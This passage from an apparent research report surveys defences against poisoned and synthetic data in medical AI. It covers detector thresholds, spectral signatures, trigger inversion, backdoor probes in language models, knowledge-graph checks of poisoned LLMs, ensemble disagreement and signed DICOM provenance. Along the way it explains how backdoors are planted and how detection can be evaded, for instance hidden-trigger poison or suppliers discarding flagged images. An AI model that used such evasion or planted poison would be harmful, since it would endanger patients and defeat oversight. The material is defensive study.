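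The most direct method is to train a classifier on real and synthetic images and let it find the differences. It gives each new image a score s(x), and the developer has to choose the score above which to reject an image. Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, set this threshold with n = 3,000 real X-rays that the classifier had not seen in training. For each new X-ray they calculated

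p(x) = (1 + number of those real X-rays that score at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

and flagged it if p was 0.05 or less. If 90 of the 3,000 real X-rays looked at least as suspicious as the new one, p would be 91/3,001, or about 0.03, and the software would flag it. This should limit false alarms to about 5%, provided that new real X-rays resemble the 3,000.

### Detectors on unfamiliar scans

A detector can learn features specific to one generator and fail on images from others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CTForensics* by training seven detectors on real CT slices and slices from one generator, HA-GAN, then testing them on HA-GAN and nine other generators. Half of the test slices were real, so a detector that called everything real would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary image network (ResNet-50), the best existing detector (FreqNet) and the team's own CT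 detector (ESF-CTFD).

| Source of synthetic slices | ResNet-50 | FreqNet | ESF-CTFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HA-GAN (used in training) | 99.98% | 99.95% | 100.00% |
| GenerateCT (scans from text) | 50.00% | 91.12% | 99.95% |
| Text2CT (scans from text) | 50.05% | 93.08% | 99.22% |
| MedSyn (scans from text) | 100.00% | 53.55% | 80.75% |
| CT-GAN (altered tumours) | 50.00% | 98.46% | 89.83% |
| Stable Diffusion (altered tumours) | 50.00% | 97.93% | 91.12% |
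| Average of all ten generators | 62.31% | 86.51% | 96.01% |

ResNet-50 was almost perfect on images from HA-GAN, the generator it was trained on, but useless on images from several others. A developer who tested it only on HA-GAN would not have seen this failure. FreqNet's low score on MedSyn was largely due to a badly placed threshold, since the model still gave most synthetic slices higher scores than real ones. However, a developer would need images known to come from MedSyn to correct the threshold.

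The impressive 96% average may partly reflect the design of the test. All the real slices came from one collection, CT-RATE, while many of the synthetic ones derived from other collections. A scan with an altered tumour is mostly real tissue, so a detector could have classified some of these correctly by picking up on an unfamiliar source rather than the alteration. The test can't measure how often ESF-CTFD would reject real scans from another hospital.

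Shahriyar and colleagues trained a classifier to detect synthetic chest X-rays, using real X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and synthetic ones from one generator. It flagged 4,677 of 5,000 X-rays (93.5%) from a generator not used in training as synthetic, and only 110 of 2,297 real NIH X-rays (4.8%). But at the same threshold, it also flagged 568 of 957 real X-rays (59.4%) from another collection, Open-I.

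A developer could set a new threshold for each hospital, but this requires X-rays from that hospital that are known to be real. A buyer who doubts a vendor's data usually has none. If the buyer set the threshold using the vendor's own images, any synthetic ones among them would raise it and help other synthetic images pass as real.

*MedForge* (2026) reports more encouraging results for another detector, which was more than 89% accurate on each of four collections of medical forgeries not used in its training. Two of the collections contained no real images, so the researchers added some from MIMIC-CXR. As with the CT slices, the detector may have benefited from differences between collections.

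Detectors for ordinary images face the same difficulty but have improved. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.974 across 14 unseen generators. On a harder test in *Look Closer* (2026), one detector correctly identified 96.6% of real images but only 37.6% of synthetic ones. Neither result shows how the detectors would perform on X-rays or CT scans.

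### Compression and de-identification

Shrinking or compressing an image can remove the evidence that a detector needs. JPEG compression reduced the AUROC of Shahriyar's classifier from 0.987 to 0.841 when separating the unseen generator's X-rays from real NIH ones. A new threshold can't repair that loss, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold and the drop means that the scores of synthetic and real X-rays overlap more.

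Li and colleagues' CT detector was more robust to image alterations. Its average accuracy was 96.01% on the original slices, 95.99% with JPEG compression, 94.74% with cropping and 93.39% with added noise. Its training included blurred and compressed images, which probably helped. The test was also fairly mild, because the software altered each image with a probability of only 50%.

Neither team compared the same scans before and after de-identification. Removing names and dates from the descriptive fields should not affect a detector that reads only pixels. Masking and de-facing might, because both change the pixels. If a detector flagged such a scan, the scan would indeed have been altered, but for a legitimate reason. A hospital could avoid some of this confusion by running the detector before de-identification and any conversion to JPEG.

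### Synthetic images and malicious data

Even a perfect detector of synthetic images would miss many kinds of poisoning. The pixels are genuine in a tumour scan labelled "no tumour", a scan filed under the wrong patient, or a scan that a vendor has copied five times. The detector may also miss a small mark added to the corner of a real X-ray, since this can be done without a generative model. To find these, a developer has to check labels, search for duplicates or look for signs of poisoning in the trained model's internal representations.

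Synthetic images are not necessarily harmful. Developers use generated X-rays to add examples of rare diseases or balance a dataset, and teachers can use them to illustrate a finding. Shahriyar and colleagues point out that the same image can be acceptable when declared as synthetic training material but misleading when presented as a record of a real examination. No detector can tell from the pixels which claim the supplier made.

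A repository should not treat a clean screening result as proof that an X-ray came from a real patient. Their experiment considered a hypothetical supplier who offers synthetic X-rays as real ones, and a repository that screens each X-ray for technical quality and for signs of a generator. Of the 5,000 synthetic X-rays from the unseen generator, 152 passed both checks.

The team also let an AI model choose the 20 best-looking X-rays from a pool of 1,000. Seventeen passed the quality check, compared with eight of 20 chosen at random. Only one passed both the quality check and the detector, compared with two of the random images. Selecting images by appearance therefore did not help them get past the detector, although 20 images are too few to rule out a small advantage. The supplier in this experiment had no access to the repository's detector. A supplier with access could discard every image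 the detector flagged and submit the rest.

Images declared as synthetic need separate checks. Wang and colleagues measured whether their X-rays looked real, but not whether they showed the disease correctly, so a developer who used such images would still need a radiologist to confirm the labels. Synthetic images may also reveal information about real patients. Andrei and colleagues report that generators in earlier rounds of their competition reproduced features of their training images in the synthetic ones, so a vendor can't assume that a generated scan is anonymous.

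## Screening datasets and models for poisoned samples

A developer can search for poison in genuine scans by having people reread some of them, checking for scans that affect the model unusually, or testing the finished model's behavior. Most evidence on these methods comes from ordinary photographs and general text rather than patient data.

### Checking scans by hand

If a single supplier's batch of 20,000 scans contains 250 poisoned ones, and reviewers recognise every poisoned scan they see, checking 239 scans at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. In the example from Abtahi and colleagues, 50 institutions each supply a batch of that size to a shared pool, and only one batch is poisoned. The poisoned share falls from 1.25% to 0.025%, so reviewers would need to check 11,982 scans for the same chance.

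Developers should screen each supplier's records separately before pooling them, even though this takes almost as much work as screening the pool. Since the developer doesn't know which supplier to suspect, checking 239 records from each of the 50 means checking 11,950 in total. But a developer who keeps the batches apart can start with a new or poorly documented supplier, and finding one poisoned scan shows which batch needs a full review. Some automatic methods also work better on a single batch, where the poisoned share is 50 times higher than in the pool.

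Reviewers will also miss some poisoned scans. If a share p of the scans is poisoned and reviewers recognise only a share s of those they see, n random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − s × p)ⁿ

A 95% chance then takes many more checks:

| Share of poisoned scans that reviewers recognise | Checks within the supplier's batch | Checks across the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 239 | 11,982 |
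| 50% | 478 | 23,965 |
| 34% | 704 | 35,243 |
| 10% | 2,396 | 119,828 |

The 34% is the share of AI-edited chest X-rays that radiologists recognised in the experiment described earlier. Their false alarm rate was 7.6%, so 704 checks would turn up about three poisoned scans and 53 false alarms. If the poison is a one-pixel mark on a correctly labelled scan, reviewers may recognise almost none of the poisoned scans, and then no realistic number of checks would be enough.

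An audit that finds nothing doesn't rule out a small attack. Even if reviewers recognized every poisoned scan they saw, checking 239 scans would expose a batch with 50 poisoned scans only 45% of the time. In one fine-tuning experiment on a language model, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed.

### Spectral signatures

A model trained on poisoned scans may reveal them even if a radiologist cannot. Suppose the attacker has put a mark on scans of tumours and labelled them "no tumour". The clean scans with that label show healthy lungs, but the model can fit the poisoned ones only by relying on the mark. It therefore tends to represent them differently, and Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the difference to find them:

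1. Train a model on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Run each scan x through the model and record the output of one of its later layers, a list of numbers R(x).
3. Take all the scans with the same label, calculate their average list R̄, and subtract it from each scan's list.
4. Find the direction v along which these centred lists vary most. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition does this.
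5. Give each scan an outlier score, τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², which is the square of its distance from the average along v.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every label, remove the scans with the highest scores, and train a new model on the rest.

Poisoned scans score higher because they lie farther from the average along v. If 50 of 1,000 scans labelled "no tumour" are poisoned and lie ten units from the clean ones along v, the average is half a unit from the clean scans and 9.5 units from the poisoned ones. Ignoring natural variation, squaring these distances gives a score of 0.25 for a clean scan and about 90 for a poisoned one.

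Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs for each of ten labels. They added 250 poisoned images to one label, with a coloured pixel or small shape as the trigger. The poisoned model was still 92–93% accurate on ordinary images but assigned about 90% of triggered ones to the attacker's label. The method removed many of the poisoned images, often all of them. After retraining, the model's error rate on triggered images was within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

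The method needs the model's internal representations. When the team applied the same calculation directly to the pixels, the natural variety of the photographs hid the poison. Comparing only the overall size of each image's representation did not separate poisoned images from clean ones well either.

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method must work. Let ε be the poisoned share of the samples with a given label, μ_c and μ_p the average representations of the clean and poisoned samples, and σ a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The method separates the groups if

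‖μ_c − μ_p‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The smaller the poisoned share, the further apart the groups have to be. With 250 poisoned scans among 20,000 that share a label, the required distance is about 22σ. Among a million scans, it is about 155σ. The method can succeed at shorter distances, but the difference shows why a developer should run the calculation on each supplier's batch. Abtahi and colleagues call a poisoned share of 0.025% entirely invisible to statistical anomaly detection. That may be true when all the scans are pooled, but it doesn't follow that the same poisoned scans are invisible within one supplier's batch, where their share can be larger.

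Screening batches separately also helps because the main direction of variation in a pooled dataset may reflect differences between hospitals' scanners. The highest scores would then go to scans from an unusual machine.

The developer must also guess the largest number of poisoned samples the dataset could contain. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times that number from every label because they don't know which label the attacker chose. A developer who allowed for 250 poisoned scans would lose 375 scans per label. This hardly matters for a label with 5,000 photographs of birds, but a rare disease with 300 scans would disappear from the dataset. Scans from unusual patients are also likely to get high scores and be removed, even though a clinical model needs to learn from them.

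### Poison that does not stand out

Spectral signatures fail if the model's internal representations of poisoned samples resemble those of clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack in which the poisoned images carry correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers tested spectral signatures on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and specified which category to search. The defence flagged 135 images in each set. In most tests, none of the flagged images were poisoned, and in only one test they included almost half of the poisoned images. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 17 poisoned ones, so the poisoned images must usually have scored lower than the clean ones.

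The attackers in that experiment set out to fool people, not to defeat spectral signatures. Someone who knew that a developer used the method could aim for the same result by choosing altered scans that a similar model represents in much the same way as clean ones.

Poisoned samples can also be hard to detect when the trigger occurs naturally. Abtahi and colleagues recommend spectral signatures as a main defence against a hypothetical attack that makes a pneumonia model miss the disease in certain groups of patients, but they did not test this recommendation. The trigger in this attack is a patient trait, and many clean scans come from patients with the same trait, so the poisoned scans may not form a distinct group.

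*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same steps, label by label, to models that process program code instead of photographs. The PneumoniaMNIST experiment described earlier combined spectral signatures with a method that groups similar representations. But the poisoned share of its images was at least 40 times that in the pooled example, so it is weak evidence about whether screening would detect a few hundred altered scans among a million.

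### Labels that a model disputes

Label-error detection compares each scan's label with the prediction of a model that was not trained on that scan. The developer might divide the data into five parts, train a model on four, use it to predict the labels of the fifth, and repeat this until each part has been held out once. The developer then sends a radiologist the scans whose existing labels were assigned the lowest probability.

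Comparing each scan's label with the prediction of a model trained on other scans is a sensible way to find scattered mistakes, such as those of a tired annotator, because the model learns the right answer from thousands of similar scans. But this method can easily miss a backdoor. If the developer splits the data at random, each model trains on about 200 of the 250 poisoned scans and may learn to associate the mark with the attacker's label. If so, it will predict that label for the other 50, and their false labels will look correct.

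Holding out one supplier at a time should work better. The mark does not appear in the other 49 suppliers' scans, so a model trained on them should detect the tumours and contradict the false labels. Suppose its predictions contradict all 250 false labels and 5% of the 19,750 correct ones. This would flag about 1,240 scans, a fifth of them poisoned, and a radiologist who checked 14 of these at random would have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. Without this step, the radiologist would need to check 239 scans from the whole batch for the same chance.

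The example is optimistic, because models are often less accurate on scans from an unfamiliar hospital, so their predictions would disagree with more of the correct labels. The method also fails if the attacker's scans reach the developer through several suppliers, as could happen if two brokers resell the same images. It can't detect poisoned scans that have correct labels, because there is no wrong label to find.

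### Searching a finished model for a trigger

A hospital that buys a finished model has no training data to screen. The largest effort to test such models was TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that published its final report in January 2026. Starting in 2020, teams competed to distinguish models with backdoors from clean ones. The programme excluded methods that search the training data for poison, because many organisations use models from outside suppliers and never see that data.

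Some teams looked for backdoors by checking the model's parameters for statistical anomalies. Reese and colleagues report that this method is fast, needs no test inputs and works best on small models when the tester has a reference set. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect.

The most successful approach was arguably trigger inversion, in which software works backwards from the model to the trigger. For images, a typical version looks for a small pattern that turns every answer into the same one. If t is the suspected target label, z a pattern, and w a mask that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, the software searches for the w and z that minimise

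Σᵢ ℓ(θ; (1 − w) × xᵢ + w × z, t) + λ × |w|

The model's parameters θ stay fixed. The first term is small if the pattern makes the model output t on clean scans xᵢ, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises large masks. The tester repeats the search for every label. Any model will change its output if the pattern covers the whole scan, but a label that needs only a few pixels is suspicious. A model that outputs only "tumour" or "no tumour" gives the tester just two masks to compare, so it is harder to judge whether one is unusually small.

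The search takes a lot of computation, and the tester still has to interpret what it finds. One TrojAI team built FEUD, a tool that recovers a trigger and then uses image generators to make it look more natural. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify the recovered triggers from lists of eight options. They recognised a clownfish 92% of the time and a fork 85%, but a strawberry only 17% and an apple 3%. FEUD and most of its competitors did badly on triggers that changed the style of a whole image, such as a wood-grain texture. An unusual grain or contrast across a whole CT scan might also be hard to recover.

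The search can also find weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. A clinical model might similarly learn to associate one hospital's side marker with disease because that hospital treats the sickest patients. A tester might not be able to tell this from an attack, but the fault would be worth fixing either way.

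In the TrojAI programme, detection methods that worked for one kind of model often failed on another, and adapting them took a lot of work. The programme covered image classification, language, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity, but had no separate category for medicine. A hospital should therefore not assume that a detector with a good TrojAI score will work on a CT model.

### Language models and weak backdoors

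Reese and colleagues call large language models a security crisis. They argue that traditional detection is infeasible because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Yet in one TrojAI round on language models, the best entries from four teams perfectly separated poisoned from clean models in the original test set. That round used fixed phrases as triggers and fixed responses, and every backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time. Software can therefore find strong, simple backdoors, but a trigger such as "an elderly patient who plays down chest pain" would be much harder to detect.

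The same four detectors performed less consistently on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors affected detection much less, with a median fall in AUROC of under 0.05. Weak backdoors matter in medicine because a hospital may use a model on thousands of patients, so a trigger that works one time in three could still hurt many people. Weak backdoors may also need fewer poisoned samples.

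In another experiment, researchers tried to detect backdoors while the model was processing text. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal representations, to recognise when a backdoor was active in 40 language models. The median AUROC of the best probe for each backdoor was 0.993. The mean was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to give the unwanted response directly after the trigger, but fell to 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later in the text.

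A hospital could not use these probes to search for an unknown backdoor, because the researchers trained them on examples with the known trigger. The probes might help monitor a model after someone has found the trigger. In a separate test, the researchers broke one question-answering model's representations into simpler features, but could not identify a feature that corresponded to the backdoor.

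Software can also highlight the parts of an input that influenced a model's answer. Chang and colleagues note that this helped expose the chest X-ray backdoor described earlier, whose trigger was a patch of a few pixels. A radiologist might see the software highlight the corner of an image instead of the lungs. But the highlighting can reveal a backdoor only on an X-ray that contains the trigger. An attacker who can see the explanations may also be able to manipulate them.

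Reese and colleagues describe it as an unsolved problem to remove a detected backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance, because some of the weakness may remain. A developer who still has the training data can discard the suspect batch and retrain the model. A hospital that has only the finished model would have to rely on the vendor to do this.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

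One way to screen a language model is to check what it writes. A knowledge graph stores medical facts as links between concepts, such as "loperamide – treats – diarrhoea". Alber and colleagues poisoned models with false medical articles, then checked the models' output against the relationships in such a graph.

The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, a measure called recall, and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall, R, with precision, P, the share of flagged content that is really harmful:

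F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The implied precision is about 80%. For every 1,000 harmful passages, the check would catch 919, miss 81, and wrongly flag about 226 harmless ones. That precision depends on how common harmful passages were in the test. A hospital's model would presumably produce far fewer harmful passages, so a larger share of the alerts would be false.

*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) independently tested the approach with a system called FAITH. The tests used ordinary language models, so they show how well a graph can be used to assess medical text but don't measure its ability to detect poisoning. GPT-4o first breaks an answer into claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The software then matches the subject and object to entries in the Unified Medical Language System, which has 3.4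 million concepts and more than 23 million relationships, and finds the shortest path between them.

A short path is not enough to support a claim, because a drug and a disease may have a direct link that says the drug is dangerous. FAITH therefore measures how closely the relations r₁ to r_k along the path match the relation r in the claim:

S = (1/k) × Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ cos(rᵢ, r)

Here cos is the similarity between the embeddings of two relations. The full score also gives less weight to paths through very general concepts, such as "disease", and accounts for how often the relations occur together. FAITH then averages the scores of all the claims in the answer.

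Twenty UK clinicians rated answers to questions from a set of 16. Their ratings correlated more strongly with FAITH's scores (0.70) than with those of any other automatic method tested. FAITH was less good at finding the exact mistake. It identified the claim that clinicians marked as the most incorrect in an answer with a precision of 65% and a recall of 59%. That claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring ones 83.6% of the time, but a clinician would still have to read the flagged passages.

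If a concept in a claim is missing from the graph, FAITH labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score, so a false statement about a very new drug could go undetected. Errors in extracting claims also affect the result, and performance fell when Zhou and colleagues deleted 20% of the graph's concepts or added 20% false links. The system also relies on GPT-4o, and a poisoned language model in that role could omit important claims.

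The knowledge graph itself could be a target. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues consider whether someone could use a language model to corrupt knowledge graphs that software builds from medical papers. The Unified Medical Language System combines more than 200 established vocabularies, so it should be harder to corrupt with a few fake papers.

Even with a perfect graph, the software would miss answers that are true in general but wrong for the patient. For example, it would confirm the accurate remark about mesna that the poisoned BioGPT model added to its wrong advice on diarrhoea. To flag that advice, the software would have to relate it to the question. It also can't detect omissions. If a poisoned model leaves a tumour out of a radiology report, every remaining sentence may be correct.

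### Disagreement between models

MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity) is a proposal to run several different models on the same patient and show doctors where their outputs differ. Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2025) introduced it as an aid to diagnosis in *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI*. They wanted doctors to see diagnoses that a majority vote would hide, such as a regional disease that only one model identifies. Their demonstration used more than 30 language models on invented cases, and they describe it as an illustration rather than a validated clinical tool.

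Abtahi and colleagues (2026) propose using the same idea to detect poisoning. A poisoned model should start to disagree with the others on the patients the attack affects. A hospital would first measure how often the models normally disagree, then look for unusual increases, particularly within one group of patients or on one kind of decision. It could also compare a model with its earlier versions.

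Hospitals need to track disagreements between models within patient groups as well as overall. Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 scans a year, its models normally disagree on 4% of them, and a backdoor changes the answer on 20. Total disagreements would rise from 400 to about 419, which is within normal random variation. If all 20 scans come from a patient group with 200 scans a year, disagreements in that group would rise from 8 to about 27, which is very unlikely to be chance. The hospital would notice only if it happened to track that group, and only after the model had misread real patients' scans.

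The normal level of disagreement may also be much higher than 4%. Abtahi and colleagues cite a rate of 3–5% for expert radiologists, but agreement among the language models in the 2025 demonstration ranged from 95% on some invented cases to 48% on a case of dementia with Lewy bodies. A poisoned model would be hard to pick out among models that normally disagree that much.

Nobody has validated MEDLEY as a defence against poisoning. Abtahi and colleagues call all their configurations theoretical and leave open the false alarm rate, the number of alerts, the extra work for clinicians and the cost of running several models. They also acknowledge that a change in medical practice can look like poisoning, because a new model may rightly disagree with an old one.

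The alarm, like any comparison between vendors' models, fails if the models share a poisoned source. Abtahi and colleagues also count different designs and training methods as protection, but an image network and a vision transformer trained on the same marked scans can both learn to associate the mark with "no tumour".

If several current models agree with each other but differ from their earlier versions, Abtahi and colleagues take this as a sign of legitimate change. This rule could make matters worse, because the same pattern would appear if all the developers had bought a new dataset from the same poisoned supplier and retrained their models on it. Before relying on MEDLEY, a hospital would have to ask each developer which suppliers its data came from, including the hospitals and vendors behind any broker.

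## Recording and verifying where data came from

Suppliers can misstate where their scans came from, so developers need a way to check. Cryptography can show that a scan is the same one a hospital sent, but it is harder to use once someone has de-identified the scan, and it can't show that the scan was genuine to begin with.

### One delivery of scans

Suppose a hospital de-identifies 1,000 chest CTs and sends them to a vendor, which resells them to a developer. Before sending the files, the hospital computes a cryptographic hash of each one, commonly with SHA-256. If anyone later alters a file, its hash will no longer match the original hash. Hashes alone offer little protection, because someone who altered a scan on the way could also replace its hash.

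A digital signature solves this problem. The hospital has two keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it gives to everyone. To sign data x, it computes

σ = Sign(private key, H(x))

where H(x) is the hash of x. Anyone with the public key can check that σ matches x, but only someone with the private key can make a valid σ. A certificate from an organisation that both sides trust confirms that the public key belongs to the hospital.

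The hospital writes and signs a manifest, a single file that lists the hashes of all 1,000 scans and their reports with a release number and date. If it signed each scan separately, 50 could go missing without anyone noticing.

The vendor rejects 40 incomplete scans and adds a table of labels. It then signs its own manifest, which contains the hash of the hospital's manifest, the hashes of the 960 remaining scans, the hash of the label table and a list of the rejected scans. The developer receives everything and makes four checks:

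1. Both signatures and both certificates are valid.
2. The hash of every file matches the vendor's manifest.
3. The hash of every scan also appears in the hospital's manifest.
4. The 40 missing scans are the ones the vendor says it rejected.

If the vendor had added 250 scans of its own or altered some of the hospital's, the third check would expose them. False labels would pass, because the vendor made the label table, but the vendor's signature would show who was responsible.

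A valid signature shows whose key signed the data and that nobody has changed the data since, but not that the data is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that signed statements about an image's origin may be inaccurate, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded. If an insider edits a scan before the hospital signs it, or a radiologist misses a tumour, the signature will protect the false scan or diagnosis just as well as a true one. Berghoff and colleagues recommend cryptography to protect data in transit from a trusted source, but warn that an attacker may have poisoned the data before it was sent.

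Signatures from the hospitals that supplied the data are better evidence of its origin than a signature from the vendor. Surgisphere could have signed its entire database, but that would have proved only that the database came from Surgisphere. Valid signatures from 671 hospitals would have been much harder to produce. A vendor that keeps its sources confidential could let an independent auditor check the hospitals' signatures.

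### How de-identification breaks a signature

The signatures in this example remain valid because the hospital signed the scans after de-identifying them. This is the simplest arrangement, but it cannot detect changes made between scanning and signing. To detect those, the scanner would have to sign the original image, and de-identifying the image would then invalidate the signature.

DICOM (2024) lists what a scanner's signature must cover, including the pixels, the UIDs and any details of the equipment. When software de-identified Billy Rogers's X-ray, it replaced the study UID and removed the device's serial number. Either change would invalidate the signature even though the pixels stayed the same. The list omits the patient's name and ID, so if a scanner signed only the required fields, someone could file the scan under another patient without invalidating the signature.

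De-identification software has to remove the old signature. It could first verify that signature and then add its own to the new file, but DICOM does not require this.

DICOM allows several signatures in one file, so the scanner could sign the pixels alone, and that signature would remain valid after de-identification software changed the names and UIDs. But it would not tie the pixels to the rest of the file, so someone could move a signed image of a tumour into another patient's file. The signature would also become invalid if the software masked text in the image or removed a face.

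A redactable signature lets someone remove fields without invalidating the rest. In a simple version, the hospital combines each field vᵢ with a random value sᵢ and computes

hᵢ = H(sᵢ, vᵢ)

It then signs the list of these hashes. To remove the patient's name, the software deletes the name and its random value but leaves the hash. The developer can still check the signature and every remaining field. The developer can also see that a field is missing, but not what it contained.

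*Redactable and Sanitizable Signature Schemes* (2023) gives an example of using redactable signatures: removing personal details from patient data for a study. It also describes "sanitizable" signatures, which let a chosen party change certain fields, and notes that research on both kinds is relatively limited. If the hospital let software change pixels to mask names, the same permission would let it erase a tumour. *Enhancing Privacy Controls for Patients* describes a system in which patients remove parts of a record that their doctor has signed, then add their own signature to show who made the changes.

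Alternatively, the de-identification software could sign a statement that links the two versions of the file:

(H(original), H(result), software version, settings)

Together with the scanner's signature on the original, this gives the developer an unbroken chain from the scanner to the delivered file. It works for any change, including de-facing, and uses only standard cryptography. However, the developer must trust the signer that the change was legitimate. If someone tampered with the software, it could erase a nodule and still sign the statement.

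A zero-knowledge proof could reduce the need for trust because it proves a fact about data without revealing the data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes PhotoProof, which proves that an edited picture came from a signed original through permitted changes such as cropping and rotation. Another system can prove in under a second that an ultra-high-definition picture was correctly redacted.

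For a medical scan, such a proof could show that nothing outside the masked area had changed, without revealing the name underneath. At one second per slice, the proof for a 300-slice CT scan would take five minutes. It would not show whether the mask covered a name or a tumour. A system for medical scans would also have to handle the descriptive fields that de-identification changes.

The remaining option is for a trusted party, usually the hospital, to keep the originals and compare them with the developer's copies on request. This works even for old scans that nobody signed, and the hospital can also check the biopsy result. *Scalable radiotherapy data curation infrastructure for deep-learning based autosegmentation of organs-at-risk* describes a hospital system that can trace de-identified scans back to the original patient. But comparing scans this way requires a codebook or similar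 link between the originals and the copies, which creates a privacy risk.

For most hospitals, the most practical choice is probably to combine a signed statement with stored originals. The statement identifies the original, so the hospital can check whether the change was legitimate. Redactable signatures and zero-knowledge proofs would give developers stronger guarantees without access to the originals, but hospitals would need software that can produce them.

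### Whether a published hash can identify a patient

A hospital might publish its hashes so that anyone can check a copy of its data. The risk to patients depends on what it hashes. A computer can recover a hashed date of birth or patient ID by trying every possibility. A CT scan has far too many possible pixel values for that, but anyone who already has the original, such as a hospital employee, can hash it and look for a match. A match would reveal that the patient is in the dataset, which could be sensitive if the dataset covers a particular disease. DICOM notes that someone with the originals could match the pixels of de-identified images anyway, but that people may consider this risk negligible. Publishing pixel hashes adds very little risk if the images are already public and their pixels are unchanged from the originals. The risk is greater for a private dataset, because someone with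 the original scan could check whether a patient was included without having access to the dataset.

Publishing the hash of an original next to its de-identified version is more dangerous. Suppose a hospital removes only the name from a row of patient data but publishes the hash of the full row. Anyone could try names from a directory in that row until the hash matched. This would be much harder with a DICOM file, because the attacker would also have to guess the old UIDs and every other value that the de-identification software had changed.

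The hospital can prevent such guessing by adding a secret random value to each file before hashing it. It would give that value only to people entitled to check the file, so the public could no longer verify it.

### DICOM signatures in practice

DICOM has included digital signatures since 2001, but hospitals can't assume that files will have them. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer wrote in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (2020) that most scanners did not support them. An earlier paper, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results*, attributed the problem to the lack of a widely used system for issuing and checking certificates. Signing is still optional, and the standard leaves certificate management to each site.

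Manufacturers would have to build signing into their scanners. Until they do, a hospital could place a small computer between the scanner and the archive to sign each image as it passes, as Eichelberg and colleagues describe. This would expose the kind of tampering that Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated, but only if the attacker intercepted the scan after it was signed.

Archives would have to support signatures too. One set of DICOM rules requires an archive to forward every value exactly as it arrived, which keeps the scanner's signature valid. Another requires the archive to check the signatures it receives, remove any that reformatting may have broken, and sign the parts it was able to verify. The developer may then see only the archive's signature and have to trust that the archive checked the scanner's.

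Signatures also expire, typically after a few years, because certificates run out and computers get better at breaking old methods. A timestamping service can confirm that a signature existed while its certificate was valid, but the service's own signature also expires. DICOM still permits two old hash methods, MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have made pairs of different files with the same hash. An attacker who could make such a pair might get the harmless file signed and then swap in the other one. DICOM (2025), a proposal from a Philips employee, would add a note about official limits on using these methods for new signatures. The standard's editors had assigned the proposal to someone by December 2025.

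An attacker can also delete the signature. This would not look suspicious while most scans are unsigned, so signatures protect a dataset only if the developer rejects every unsigned scan. Few developers could do that today because it would exclude most scans.

Concern about AI-generated images has renewed interest in signing scans as the scanner makes them. In March 2026, RSNA recommended that scanners automatically attach a signature linked to the technologist, and Wang and colleagues called for signatures, hash checks and transfer logs. *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation*, also from March 2026, proposes making the signature inside the sensor, partly to keep AI-generated data out of training sets. In a CT scanner, such a signature would cover the raw X-ray measurements, and the scanner's computer would still have to prove that it had reconstructed the slices correctly. These recommendations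 and research don't show that hospitals have started signing scans.

RSNA and Wang's team also recommend invisible watermarks, which are harder to remove than signatures because they are part of the pixels. But Eichelberg and colleagues warn that if only some training scans have a watermark, a model may learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease.

### Histories of patient records

For records and reports, hospitals can use FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health data. FHIR includes a Provenance record, which describes the people, organisations and processes that produced or influenced a piece of data. It might show that a laboratory system created a test result on Monday and that a named technician corrected it on Tuesday. It can also carry a digital signature.

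The history is complete only if every system that creates or changes data writes these records. The references must also be unambiguous and include a version number where versions matter. Without version numbers, a developer might see that someone corrected a result but not know whether the training set contained the old value or the new one. HL7 notes that this requirement may force some systems to start keeping versions.

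Several health organisations have written the Provenance record into their specifications. The NHS's *DM-Provenance* uses it to carry the digital signature on a prescription. A US specification for health insurers, HL7 (2026), keeps existing signatures because several parties may have handled a record. *Imaging Diagnostic Report*, a draft from the standards group IHE, uses Provenance for the signature of the practitioner who approves an imaging report. These specifications show what the record can do, but not how many hospitals use it or whether AI developers receive it.

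Berk (2025) tested similar tracing on a large scale, using extra database tables to record where each item came from. The test converted more than 2.8 million FHIR records into OMOP, a common format for research databases, and linked 1.1 million of the resulting rows to their original records. Each person's data came from an average of 6.3 source systems. If one of those systems was faulty, the database's owner could use the links to find the affected rows.

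### Edit logs and blockchains

TCIA's staff once fixed files with one-off scripts, which made changes hard to track. The newer software that Bennett and colleagues describe logs the date, user and operation or script for each correction. It also lets staff undo corrections and compare two revisions field by field.

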